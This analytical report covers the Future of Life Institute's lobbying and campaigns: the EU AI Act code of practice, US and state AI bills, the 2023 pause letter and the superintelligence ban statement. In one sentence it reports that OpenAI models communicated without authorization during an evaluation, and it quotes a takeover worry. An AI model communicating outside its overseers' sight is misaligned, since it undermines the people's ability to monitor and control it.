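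That is far from enough to show that FLI caused the loophole. Companies had lobbied for self-assessment for years, and governments insisted on exemptions for police and national security. The Act remained mostly about present uses. According to a July 2023 Fortune headline, an MEP said the Act "looks past 'existential risks'" to technology's role in everyday life.

### The code of practice

The Act states developers' duties in broad terms, so the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice that sets out the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a company a simple way to show that it complies with the Act.

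FLI used the code to push again for outside checks. Its entry in the German lobby register, *EU-KI-Gesetz* (Lobbyregister, 2024), listed its goal as regulating general-purpose models. By June 2025, the entry listed a narrower goal of having the code require review by qualified, independent third parties.

The companies lobbied in the other direction. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called an early 2025 draft "regulatory overreach". That March, lawmakers who had helped shape the Act feared that the EU would weaken its rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration (Meyer, 2025, *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*).

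FLI got part of what it wanted. The final code, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most powerful models to bring in independent evaluators, but Meta refused to sign the code. Developers can skip the evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they look for qualified evaluators and can't find any.

### Delay and enforcement

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus", a package to simplify EU digital law. It would delay the Act's high-risk rules, most of which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, by more than a year. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that the package followed Big Tech's lobbying messages, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2026). One round of talks in 2026 ended without a deal, mainly because of a dispute over machinery and medical devices (the Future of Life Institute's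 *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*).

The delay would mostly affect the original rules on uses of AI. FLI's main achievement, the duties on general-purpose models, had applied since August 2025. This may explain why the delay doesn't appear in FLI's German register entry of June 2026, where the only specific proposal is a treaty on autonomous weapons. The omnibus would also give the AI Office more power over products that developers build on their own models, which is close to what FLI had requested earlier.

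Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the strong central enforcement that Brakel and Uuk wanted in 2023, when they warned the Act could otherwise become a "paper tiger". They also asked that independent researchers have access to advanced models and that developers tell regulators about planned releases.

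FLI's ideas may now have more influence inside the Commission than its lobbyists do. *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism, and that the movement's focus on catastrophes is gaining ground there over a tradition based on human rights. FLI shares that focus, but so do many other organizations, and the officials' links to the movement don't show that FLI influenced anyone's appointment or decisions.

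## What has FLI done in Washington and the American states?

FLI has achieved much less in the United States than in Brussels. It wants companies to get government approval before releasing the most powerful AI models, and to face strict liability for the harm those models cause. It also wants a limit on computing power and, since 2025, a ban on superintelligence. Congress has enacted none of this. Several states have passed lighter safety laws, and FLI has opposed attempts in Congress to override them. Its spending on lobbying is well under half the limit set by tax law.

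### What FLI spends on lobbying

At first FLI's lobbyists worked mostly on budgets. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* lists eight bills, from the federal spending act of December 2020 to a bill for the 2024 fiscal year. Five were spending bills, and four of those covered commerce, justice and science, which includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The other three were versions of a plan to help American industry compete with China. One of them, titled the "Supreme Court Security Funding Act", became the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 after Congress replaced its original, unrelated text.

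FLI wanted more federal money for AI safety research and a stronger AI Risk Management Framework, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups. The framework, which NIST published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance on finding and reducing the risks of AI systems.

FLI's lobbyists had worked for well-placed members of Congress. Liz Albertine had been chief of staff to Rosa DeLauro, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee in 2021 and 2022. Tony Samp had advised Martin Heinrich, a senator with a long interest in AI. They contacted the House of Representatives and the Executive Office of the President, which includes the White House staff. FLI also hired a policy director, Jared Brown. He earned $124,136 in 2021, according to ProPublica, which was 96% of the wages FLI paid to non-officers.

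FLI later switched to the law firm Dentons, whose sister consultancy works for FLI in Brussels. Dentons registered to lobby the House on AI policy in general. Its filings total about $450,000 through March 2026, according to Congress Wiki, which compiles lobbying disclosures. They cover at least five quarters, so the average is at most $90,000 a quarter. In February 2026 FLI also hired BG Advocacy, a Los Angeles firm.

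| Period | Lobbying | Share of the legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023, from tax returns | About $0.8 million | About 27% |
| 2024, from the tax return | $401,201 | 40% |
| One year of Dentons' fees, at their average through March 2026 | At most $360,000 | At most 36% |

The last row leaves out state lobbying and lobbying by FLI's own staff. Organizations with in-house lobbyists don't have to file a federal report for a quarter in which they spend less than $13,000 on lobbying, as ProPublica explains.

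Lobbying was 2.3% of FLI's total spending in 2024. Dentons' fees, at $360,000 a year, would be 0.8% of what FLI spent in 2025. The legal limit on lobbying doesn't explain why FLI spends so little on it.

### What FLI asks for

FLI's early requests would have cost AI companies nothing, but after ChatGPT came out it began to ask for binding rules. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* page argues that AI companies should face safety standards "just like every single other industry", and gives airlines and pharmaceutical companies as examples.

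What FLI means by licensing is most like the approval of new medicines. A drug company can't sell a new drug until it has shown the regulator that the drug is safe and works. Under a licensing law for AI, a company that had trained a very powerful model would have to prove to a federal agency that the model was safe, with evidence that included tests by outside experts, and wait for permission to release it. At present, a regulator or a victim usually has to prove that a model was dangerous after people are already using it.

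This works better for drugs than it would for AI. A drug trial measures a few known outcomes in patients who resemble future patients, whereas nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do. An agency could test for particular dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, and refuse a licence to a model that failed, but a pass would be weaker evidence of safety than it is for a drug.

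FLI's liability proposals deal with harm after a system's release. Someone harmed by an AI system would normally have to show that its developer was negligent, which is hard when even the developer doesn't fully understand how the model works. Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only that the system caused the harm. *Keep the Future Human*, a March 2025 essay by Aguirre, proposes strict liability for systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Liability would also be "joint and several", so a victim could recover the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. Less risky systems would face ordinary rules, so a company could lower its legal risk by building tools that are narrower or easier to control.

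Liability can't deter a company from risking a disaster that would bankrupt it or leave nobody to sue it. FLI therefore also wants limits on computing power. The most capable models need huge numbers of specialized chips, which are easier to track than software. In his essay, Aguirre proposed a cap of 10²⁷ calculations for training a model, 100 times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and a second cap of 10²⁰ calculations per second for running it. Companies would have to account for the computing power they use, and security features in the chips could help to enforce the caps. But researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each calculation, so a fixed cap would gradually allow more capable models.

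In October 2025 FLI went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Licensing would let companies build a system before asking to release it, but the prohibition would stop them from building it, because FLI fears that people could lose control of a superintelligent system before its release. To turn this into law, Congress would have to define superintelligence by something inspectors can measure during training and decide who judges whether scientists agree. FLI's short public statement left both questions open.

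### The Senate forums of 2023

FLI had its best chance to put licensing before Congress in autumn 2023, when Heinrich and three other senators, led by Chuck Schumer, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" with company leaders, researchers and campaigners. Tegmark attended the second, on innovation, in October. Samp's old connection with Heinrich may have helped him get in, but Tegmark would probably have been invited anyway, because he had become well known that spring for the letter calling for a pause in AI development.

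The same week, FLI published *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, a joint letter with Encode, the youth group it later funded. The two groups wanted licensing and liability to address both present harms and future dangers. The proposal didn't seem far-fetched at the time, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should consider licensing the most capable models.

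The forums ended in May 2024 with a "roadmap" in which the senators recommended that the government spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence. They left regulation to congressional committees and did not propose a licensing agency. Congress passed no general law on AI safety before the elections that November.

FLI had no more success with the Trump administration, which asked the public in early 2025 for ideas for its AI Action Plan. FLI suggested mandatory off-switches and a moratorium on AI that people couldn't control, and argued that such AI would threaten the president's authority. The plan, released in July 2025, mostly aimed to speed up AI development.

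### California's SB 1047

FLI had meanwhile turned to California, where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters. Its report for 2024 describes SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, as the centre of its American work that year.

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut down every copy of the model under their control. If a developer broke these rules and its model caused a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack, the state's attorney general could have sued. The bill was milder than what FLI had asked Congress for because it did not require a licence.

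Other groups, including Encode, were the official sponsors of SB 1047. FLI contributed by bringing in allies. Its campaign against deepfakes had created a coalition with Encode, the campaign group ControlAI and the National Organization for Women, and FLI says this coalition was "instrumental" in supporting the bill. FLI doesn't give evidence that the coalition changed particular votes.

The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, even though a small model used in a hospital or power grid might be more dangerous than a large one doing trivial work. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, as had several Democratic members of Congress from California.

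FLI predicted that it was "only a matter of time" before similar bills succeeded, and it was largely right. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The law does not require audits or include a shutdown rule. New York adopted an AI safety law in December 2025. In 2026, Illinois passed a bill that FLI described in its newsletter as the strongest in America.

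### The fight over state laws

These state laws gave AI companies a reason to want a federal law that would override them, which lawyers call preemption. The companies complain that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow. FLI worries that Congress would remove the only binding American rules without replacing them with anything as strong.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. FLI campaigned against the provision, and the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. FLI says its deepfakes coalition also played a part in the Senate debates on preemption. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected. The governors probably mattered most, because the bill needed Republican votes.

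Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reports that by November 2025 Republican lawmakers were "again shopping language" to block state laws. When that effort also failed, President Trump signed an executive order in December. Because a president can't cancel state laws by decree, the order threatens states with lawsuits and the loss of federal funds. The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026) adds that it tells the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state rules.

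The White House followed this with a four-page list of priorities for Congress. In spring 2026 Axios still described overriding the state laws as "a distant goal". In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a House bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years. Their draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

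Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that by September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. None had settled the question by the midterm elections in November. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the differences between states to continue, but thinks the Democrats' gains could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

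FLI and its allies have blocked the proposed ban on state laws for a year and a half, and the ban's proposed length has shrunk from ten years to three. They have had no comparable success in getting Congress to pass a law they want.

### Florida

FLI had an unusual partner in this fight: Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who wanted a state "AI bill of rights" to protect children who talk to chatbots. After Trump's order, he said he would go ahead anyway. He argued that harmful chatbots have nothing to do with the race against China, because "China is not even competing in that" (Central Florida Public Media, *DeSantis says his AI bill of rights will move forward*, 2025).

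In March 2026 DeSantis directed state agencies to work with FLI on two projects. One is a curriculum to teach crisis counsellors how to recognize when a chatbot has contributed to someone's distress, dependency or harmful behaviour. The other is an online form for parents, teachers or anyone else to report harm from an AI product to the state. Officials would analyse the reports to inform future laws and regulations. Hardin (2026) announced the projects for FLI in *Governor DeSantis Directs Florida State Agencies to Partner*, which did not cite a formal executive order.

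At a public discussion that month, Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark described how chatbots build rapport with vulnerable users and manipulate them, according to a summary on Citizen Portal, a website that covers government meetings. The curriculum is a direct response to a complaint from a mother on the panel, who said therapists had not known how to recognize or treat the problem.

FLI announced this as the first formal partnership between a governor's office and a leading AI safety organization, and promised details of the training "in the coming months". Its monthly newsletter headlines since then don't mention a launch of either project, though each lists only a few items. DeSantis put his bill of rights on the agenda of a special legislative session that began on 28 April. The Florida Governor's Office (2026) asked legislators to add exemptions from public records law, where needed, for investigations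 into alleged AI harms.

Neither project would help stop a company from building superintelligence. Their value to FLI is mostly political. A reporting form could supply evidence for lawsuits and bills, and a popular cause such as child safety gives FLI allies in a party whose president opposes state regulation. Helping a state agency train counsellors isn't an attempt to influence legislation, so the cost shouldn't count towards FLI's lobbying limit.

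### Would licensing protect the leading companies?

Critics have long argued that FLI's proposals would help the companies it wants to restrain. InfluenceWatch reports this criticism of FLI's proposed limits on open models, which anyone can download and change. Critics argue that if only a few rich companies could get permission to offer powerful AI, they would have less competition and could charge more for it.

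The economics support the critics. Much of the cost of safety tests, audits and lawyers is the same for a large company as for a small one. If that fixed cost came to $5 million a model, it would add 5% to the cost of a $100 million model and 50% to the cost of a $10 million one. Large companies can also afford lobbyists to help write the rules. Altman's support for licensing in 2023 made many people suspect that OpenAI wanted rules that would put smaller competitors at a disadvantage.

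FLI answers that the strictest rules should apply only to the most powerful systems. SB 1047 would not have applied to the $10 million model. A company that can spend $100 million on one training run can probably afford an audit, and the price of chips already keeps nearly everyone else out of that market.

The companies' behaviour since 2023 also counts against the theory. OpenAI, Google and Meta all fought SB 1047, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Companies that expected licensing to protect them would have reason to welcome it. Still, a company may oppose a rule that costs it money now and later find that the rule keeps out rivals.

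FLI's answer will remain a good one only if the threshold rises over time. Chips get cheaper, so a fixed limit of 10²⁶ calculations will eventually cover small companies and perhaps universities. SB 1047's dollar limit would have helped prevent this. FLI's comparisons with other industries are also less reassuring than it suggests. Two companies make most of the world's large passenger jets, and small biotechnology firms often sell their drugs to large ones because they can't pay for the final trials. Safety rules partly explain both patterns.

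Open models are harder to regulate. A regulator can order a company to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own computers, but nobody can recall the copies of a published model, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. An agency that took this seriously would have to refuse permission to open models that it would allow in closed form. That would weaken one of the main sources of competition for the leading companies, and it wouldn't stop developers abroad from publishing their own models.

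FLI can defend this only by arguing that the danger from the most powerful open models justifies the loss of competition. That argument is strong for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but not for most open models in use, and a licensing law that covered those would deserve the criticism. The criticism is much weaker against a ban on superintelligence, which would affect the leading companies first.

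### FLI's money beside everyone else's

FLI is a small lobbyist by Washington's standards. Meta alone spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company, according to Bloomberg figures in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. That is about 65 times what FLI reported for 2024, though Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* counts only what lobbyists received for AI-related work, which came to almost $130 million in 2025. A year of Dentons' fees from FLI would be less than 0.3% of that total.

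Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI that year. Even other safety advocates spend more than FLI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also campaigns for AI rules, reported spending $230,000 on lobbying in a single quarter (U.S. Senate, 2024).

Election money has grown even faster. Technology executives and investors fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports lighter regulation. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on advertising for or against candidates, as long as it doesn't give them money or coordinate with them. Leading the Future had $31.5 million left at the end of June 2026, after sending $10 million to each of two affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

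Public First Action is its main opponent. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* describes it as a bipartisan non-profit with ties to three political committees, one supporting Republicans, one supporting Democrats and one supporting both. Anthropic gave it $20 million. As of April that was the only publicly known donation to the group, because federal election law doesn't require it to name its donors (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)).

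| Organization | What the money is | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| FLI | Lobbying, 2024 | $0.4 million |
| Anthropic | Lobbying, first quarter of 2026 | $1.6 million |
| Meta | Lobbying on all subjects, 2025 | $26.3 million |
| FLI | Advertising campaign from February 2026 | Up to $8 million |
| Leading the Future | Cash in hand, end of June 2026 | $31.5 million |
| Public First Action | Total raised | More than $80 million |

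FLI probably has access to more money than either election group, but as a 501(c)(3) it may not support or oppose any candidate, either directly or by giving money to a super PAC. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit that may lobby without limit and may take part in elections if that isn't its main activity, though its donors can't deduct their gifts from their taxes.

FLI's directors also could not easily multiply its $1 million lobbying limit by creating more charities. A charity reports on the IRS's *Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025) whether it belongs to an "affiliated group". Charities can form such a group if their boards overlap enough for one to control another, and the group then shares a single limit. FLI, Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation have several directors in common.

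A 501(c)(3) may advertise about issues in an election year if the advertisements don't favour a candidate, openly or by implication. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced FLI's $8 million campaign as a response to the industry's political committees, which were trying to elect their preferred candidates. The campaign began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Hardin said these states were chosen because several of them were considering AI bills. All five also elected a US senator in November 2026.

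Lawsuits are another way to influence policy without lobbying. In 2026 FLI opened an online hub on AI litigation and filed a brief as an outside party in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI.

Many charities get around the election ban by setting up a sister 501(c)(4) that raises its own money. FLI doesn't appear to have done so. Its FAQ page names one affiliate, the Future of Life Foundation, which is also a charity, as is Lightcone. FLI could also give money to another group's 501(c)(4), but only for charitable purposes. Its published grants include none of this kind to Public First Action or Leading the Future. FLI's directors and donors can still support candidates with their own money.

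## What did the 2023 pause letter and the later campaigns achieve?

FLI is best known for a March 2023 letter in which it asked the leading AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. None did. The letter probably led governments to take up the dangers of advanced AI somewhat sooner, though ChatGPT had already alarmed many of them. FLI now appeals to the public instead of the companies, campaigning for a ban on superintelligence alongside unions, churches and politicians from the American left and right. Over a million people have signed its 2026 declaration, but Congress hasn't acted on it.

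### A six-month pause

OpenAI released GPT-4, the most capable language model of its time, on 14 March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's response dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of models more powerful than GPT-4.

The pause had to be public and verifiable, and every important developer had to join. If the companies couldn't arrange that quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety rules strict enough to make a system safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and independent experts were to audit compliance. Other AI research and the use of models already on the market could continue.

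FLI argued that the laboratories were in a race nobody controlled, building systems that even their makers couldn't understand or predict. It asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take every job, or eventually outnumber and replace humans, and said "unelected tech leaders" shouldn't decide. FLI also quoted OpenAI, which had recently written that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems and might need to limit how fast they increased computing power. FLI agreed and said that point had come.

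The letter's closing requests to policymakers got much less attention than its call for a pause. FLI wanted regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on AI-made content, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

FLI didn't define "more powerful than GPT-4" in the letter. Its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested measuring this by the amount of computation used in training. That is a sensible measure, but OpenAI had refused to disclose the figure for GPT-4, so outsiders couldn't have told which training runs exceeded it.

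### Who signed, and why

FLI's staff wrote the letter. They consulted the heads of several AI non-profits, as well as the researchers Yoshua Bengio, who won computing's highest honour, the Turing Award, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The other signatories first saw the text when FLI asked them to sign it.

Someone shared the pause letter on social media before FLI was ready, and pranksters added the names of people who had never agreed to it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had to announce that he hadn't signed. FLI tightened its checks afterwards, and now confirms each signatory's email address, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review the entry. It marks a signature as "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the person or can point to a public declaration.

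More than 1,100 people had signed when Fortune (2023) reported the letter on 29 March, and the total has since reached 31,810. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak received most of the press coverage. The signatories also included two heads of AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, and some engineers at DeepMind, according to Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs*. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the letter.

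The signatories had different worries about AI and different views of the pause. Musk feared that AI might threaten humanity's existence. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, was more worried about propaganda, and thought the letter was imperfect but right in spirit. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT students who interviewed early signatories that year, found that relatively few were chiefly worried about human extinction. Bengio endorsed the six-month pause outright. Mostaque signed although he didn't think six months was the best idea.

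This made the letter a good measure of unease about the speed of AI development, but not of support for any particular remedy.

### The critics

The angriest response came from people whose work FLI had cited. To support its claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks, the letter's first note cites a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a fourth author. The paper instead covers biased training data, environmental costs, and people's tendency to see understanding in text that a machine has assembled from patterns. Its authors thought FLI was repeating the mistake they had warned about.

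They also thought FLI was directing attention to imaginary dangers while companies exploited workers, took other people's data and concentrated power. Gebru called the letter's scenario dystopian science fiction. Mitchell said that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

FLI replied that it cared about both kinds of harm, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for action by American regulators against misleading claims about AI. FLI did care about both, but a pause on training future models would have done nothing about a biased hiring tool already on sale. The letter's closing requests for audits and liability would have helped with such tools, and FLI might have met less hostility if it had put them first.

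Other critics thought a pause was impossible. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to stop would solve anything. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI, called the letter virtue signalling. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for two decades, complained that FLI was asking for too little. He wanted an indefinite pause because he thought making superintelligence safe might take decades.

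FLI answered that only a handful of companies could train such large models, so few people had to agree. It cited the biologists who stopped some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar. But those biologists mostly worked at universities and depended on public grants, so governments could enforce the rules through funding. The AI companies in 2023 had investors who expected them to beat their competitors.

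FLI also faced questions about its supporters' motives. Musk had incorporated an AI company, X.AI, in Nevada on 9 March, less than two weeks before the date on the letter. A limit at GPT-4's level would have let a newcomer keep training until it reached that level, while OpenAI could not train anything stronger. FLI argued that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. It was probably right, since OpenAI's closest rivals needed about a year to match GPT-4, but the pause would still have narrowed the gap.

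Mitchell complained of a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI", and most people assumed the main supporter was Musk. Reuters, citing the EU Transparency Register, reported that FLI got most of its money from the Musk Foundation. By then Buterin's tokens had brought in at least 45 times as much as Musk pledged in 2015, but hardly anyone had heard about them. FLI could have told people about Buterin's donation to weaken the suspicion that it was working for Musk.

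### No laboratory stopped

Musk predicted that the leading developers would not heed the warning. A year later, Anthony Aguirre of FLI wrote that companies had instead made "vast investments" in infrastructure to train even larger systems.

OpenAI could have agreed to much of the request without changing its plans much. Altman said in April 2023 that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be "for some time". But he didn't promise to wait or let anyone check his claim.

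FLI believed that the companies would privately welcome a pause but felt unable to stop while their competitors continued. If so, each company needed assurance that the others would stop too. A letter couldn't provide that assurance, and only governments could have, through inspections and penalties. FLI had named government action as the fallback, but in 2023 no country's laws clearly allowed its government to halt a training run.

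Some companies have since moved closer to FLI's position. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if the company's global competitors agreed to it and someone could enforce the agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). A letter the following month asked the American government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) took the letter as a sign that people across competing labs increasingly shared Anthropic's worry about how fast AI is developing.

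OpenAI held back its largest planned training run that year after its models had communicated without authorization during an evaluation, as Representative Greg Casar described in a letter to Anthropic. The 2023 pause letter had not prompted OpenAI to do this, despite its 31,810 signatures. The companies' new interest in slowing down probably owes more to what their models can now do than to FLI, although FLI deserves some credit for making "pause" an ordinary word in the debate.

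### Did the letter change the debate?

FLI claimed quick results from the letter. In the same week, the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, urged governments to adopt its ethical framework for AI. Neither action is strong evidence of the letter's influence. Marc Rotenberg, the center's president, had signed the letter, so he already shared its concerns. UNESCO's member states had adopted the framework in 2021, and the letter gave the agency an occasion to promote it.

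The best evidence of the letter's influence is from Brussels. On 17 April 2023 Benifei and Tudorache, the MEPs leading work on the AI Act, and ten colleagues published a reply to FLI. They found parts of the letter needlessly alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed serious political attention, and they called for a world summit on it. Britain held one that November. By then Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed FLI's letter, was running the British government's new taskforce on advanced AI.

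The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, according to the Pew Research Center. The letter came out in the middle of that period, but so did GPT-4, and hundreds of millions of people were trying ChatGPT for the first time. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most famous AI researchers, left Google in May to speak freely about the danger. The two polls can't separate the letter's effect from the effects of these other events.

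In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), another American non-profit, published a single sentence comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. They had not signed FLI's letter two months earlier, which called for a pause rather than only an acknowledgement that AI was dangerous.

FLI's less famous requests fared better than the pause. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, a form of the tracking FLI had wanted, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Britain and the United States set up public institutes to study AI safety. Many other groups had asked for the same things, and FLI had been lobbying for some of them before the letter, so it is hard to credit the letter with any particular measure. It does seem to have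 added urgency in the spring of 2023, when officials were deciding what to do about ChatGPT.

### What Buterin's money added

FLI could have published the letter without Buterin's donation. It had been writing open letters since 2015, and it produced one in 2020, when it spent less than half a million dollars. The pause letter needed a web page and some weeks of staff time. Its influence came from its signatories, many of whom FLI had got to know at conferences before 2021.

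The money mattered more after FLI published the letter. FLI had a team ready to answer reporters, check tens of thousands of signatures and translate the letter into other languages. On 12 April it released a paper of policy recommendations, which its staff in Brussels could take directly to the people writing the AI Act.

The gift helped FLI use the attention the pause letter drew while it lasted, but it wasn't the reason people signed. The later campaigns depend on the gift much more. FLI tripled its publicity spending in 2025, and its 2026 advertising campaign alone may cost about 17 times its total spending in 2020.

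### From a pause to a prohibition

FLI published its next major appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, in October 2025. The pause letter had run to several hundred words, but the new statement was a single sentence of 30 words. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. They want governments to keep the prohibition at least until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports doing so.

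The six-month pause would have ended by itself unless someone extended it. FLI's later proposal, a prohibition on superintelligence, would last until its conditions were met, so the burden would fall on the people who want to build the system. This answers Yudkowsky's complaint about the time limit. The prohibition also doesn't cover AI short of superintelligence, such as a model only slightly more powerful than today's best, so many more people could sign without wanting to stop AI in general.

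The second condition was also new. In 2023 FLI had said that tech leaders shouldn't decide humanity's future alone, but its proposed test for restarting was technical. Under the 2025 statement, even a system that scientists considered safe would need public consent. That requirement is appealing in a democracy, but the signatories don't explain how to measure consent, and a referendum, an act of Congress and an opinion poll could give different results.

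Aguirre said the issue was urgent because superintelligence might be only a year or two away and, once it existed, "the machines are going to be in charge".

The signatories were a stranger mix than in 2023. Bengio and Wozniak signed again, and Hinton, who had not signed the pause letter, signed this time. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. Other signatories included Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, the rapper will.i.am, the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, whose production company received an FLI grant that year. The total has reached 134,015 signatures.

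FLI released the statement with a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% thought superintelligence shouldn't be developed until it was provably safe and controllable, and only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The gap is too wide to be sampling error, but FLI paid for the poll and was campaigning for one of the answers. The questions were also about a technology that doesn't exist and that many respondents had probably never thought about, and few people will object to proof of safety when no drawbacks are mentioned. The same people might answer differently if a ban meant waiting longer for new medicines, or if they thought China would ignore it. The result shows that a politician could support a ban without obvious risk, but not that many voters would choose a candidate because of it.

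### The pro-human coalition

FLI then tried to organize these unlikely allies. In early January 2026 it brought about 90 political, religious and community leaders to a Marriott in New Orleans without telling them who else was coming. The Verge first reported the meeting. The attendance figure comes from The Daily Perspective's *Strange Bedfellows* (2026), an AI-written article that draws on The Verge's reporting and gives the wrong year for the meeting.

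The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March. It has five principles:

- Humans should stay in charge.
- AI should not concentrate power in a few hands.
- Human experience, including family and community life, deserves protection.
- People should keep their agency and liberty.
- AI companies should be responsible and accountable for what they do.

The declaration also includes demands for a ban on superintelligence until developers have proved it safe, safety tests before any consumer AI product goes on sale, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems or catastrophic harm. The criminal penalties go beyond the civil liability that FLI had mostly asked for before.

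The declaration's website displays the logos of 42 organizations, including FLI, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Bannon, Rice and Bengio endorsed the declaration as individuals, as did the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader.

They joined for different reasons. A teachers' union wants to protect jobs and classrooms, a family group worries about children who confide in chatbots, and people on both the left and the right distrust a few very rich companies. FLI doesn't need them to share its view of extinction as long as they accept a ban on superintelligence as part of the package.

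But because the package is so broad, legislators can satisfy many of these groups by passing a law on children's chatbots, which would give the groups less reason to keep fighting for the ban. FLI's partnership with Florida already shows that the popular items are much easier to get.

FLI's published grants also include money for three partners that endorsed the declaration: the Center for Humane Technology, Organized Intelligence and the Institute for Family Studies. Their support may still be sincere, since FLI presumably chose grantees who already agreed with it, but it is weaker evidence of a spontaneous movement than support from the big unions, which have their own money and members.

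| | Pause letter | Statement on Superintelligence | Pro-Human AI Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published** | March 2023 | October 2025 | March 2026 |
| **Main demand** | Six-month pause above GPT-4's level | Ban with two conditions for lifting it | Five principles, including the ban |
| **Aimed mostly at** | AI companies | Governments and the public | Voters and organizations |
| **Signatures** | 31,810 | 134,015 | Over 1 million by September 2026 |

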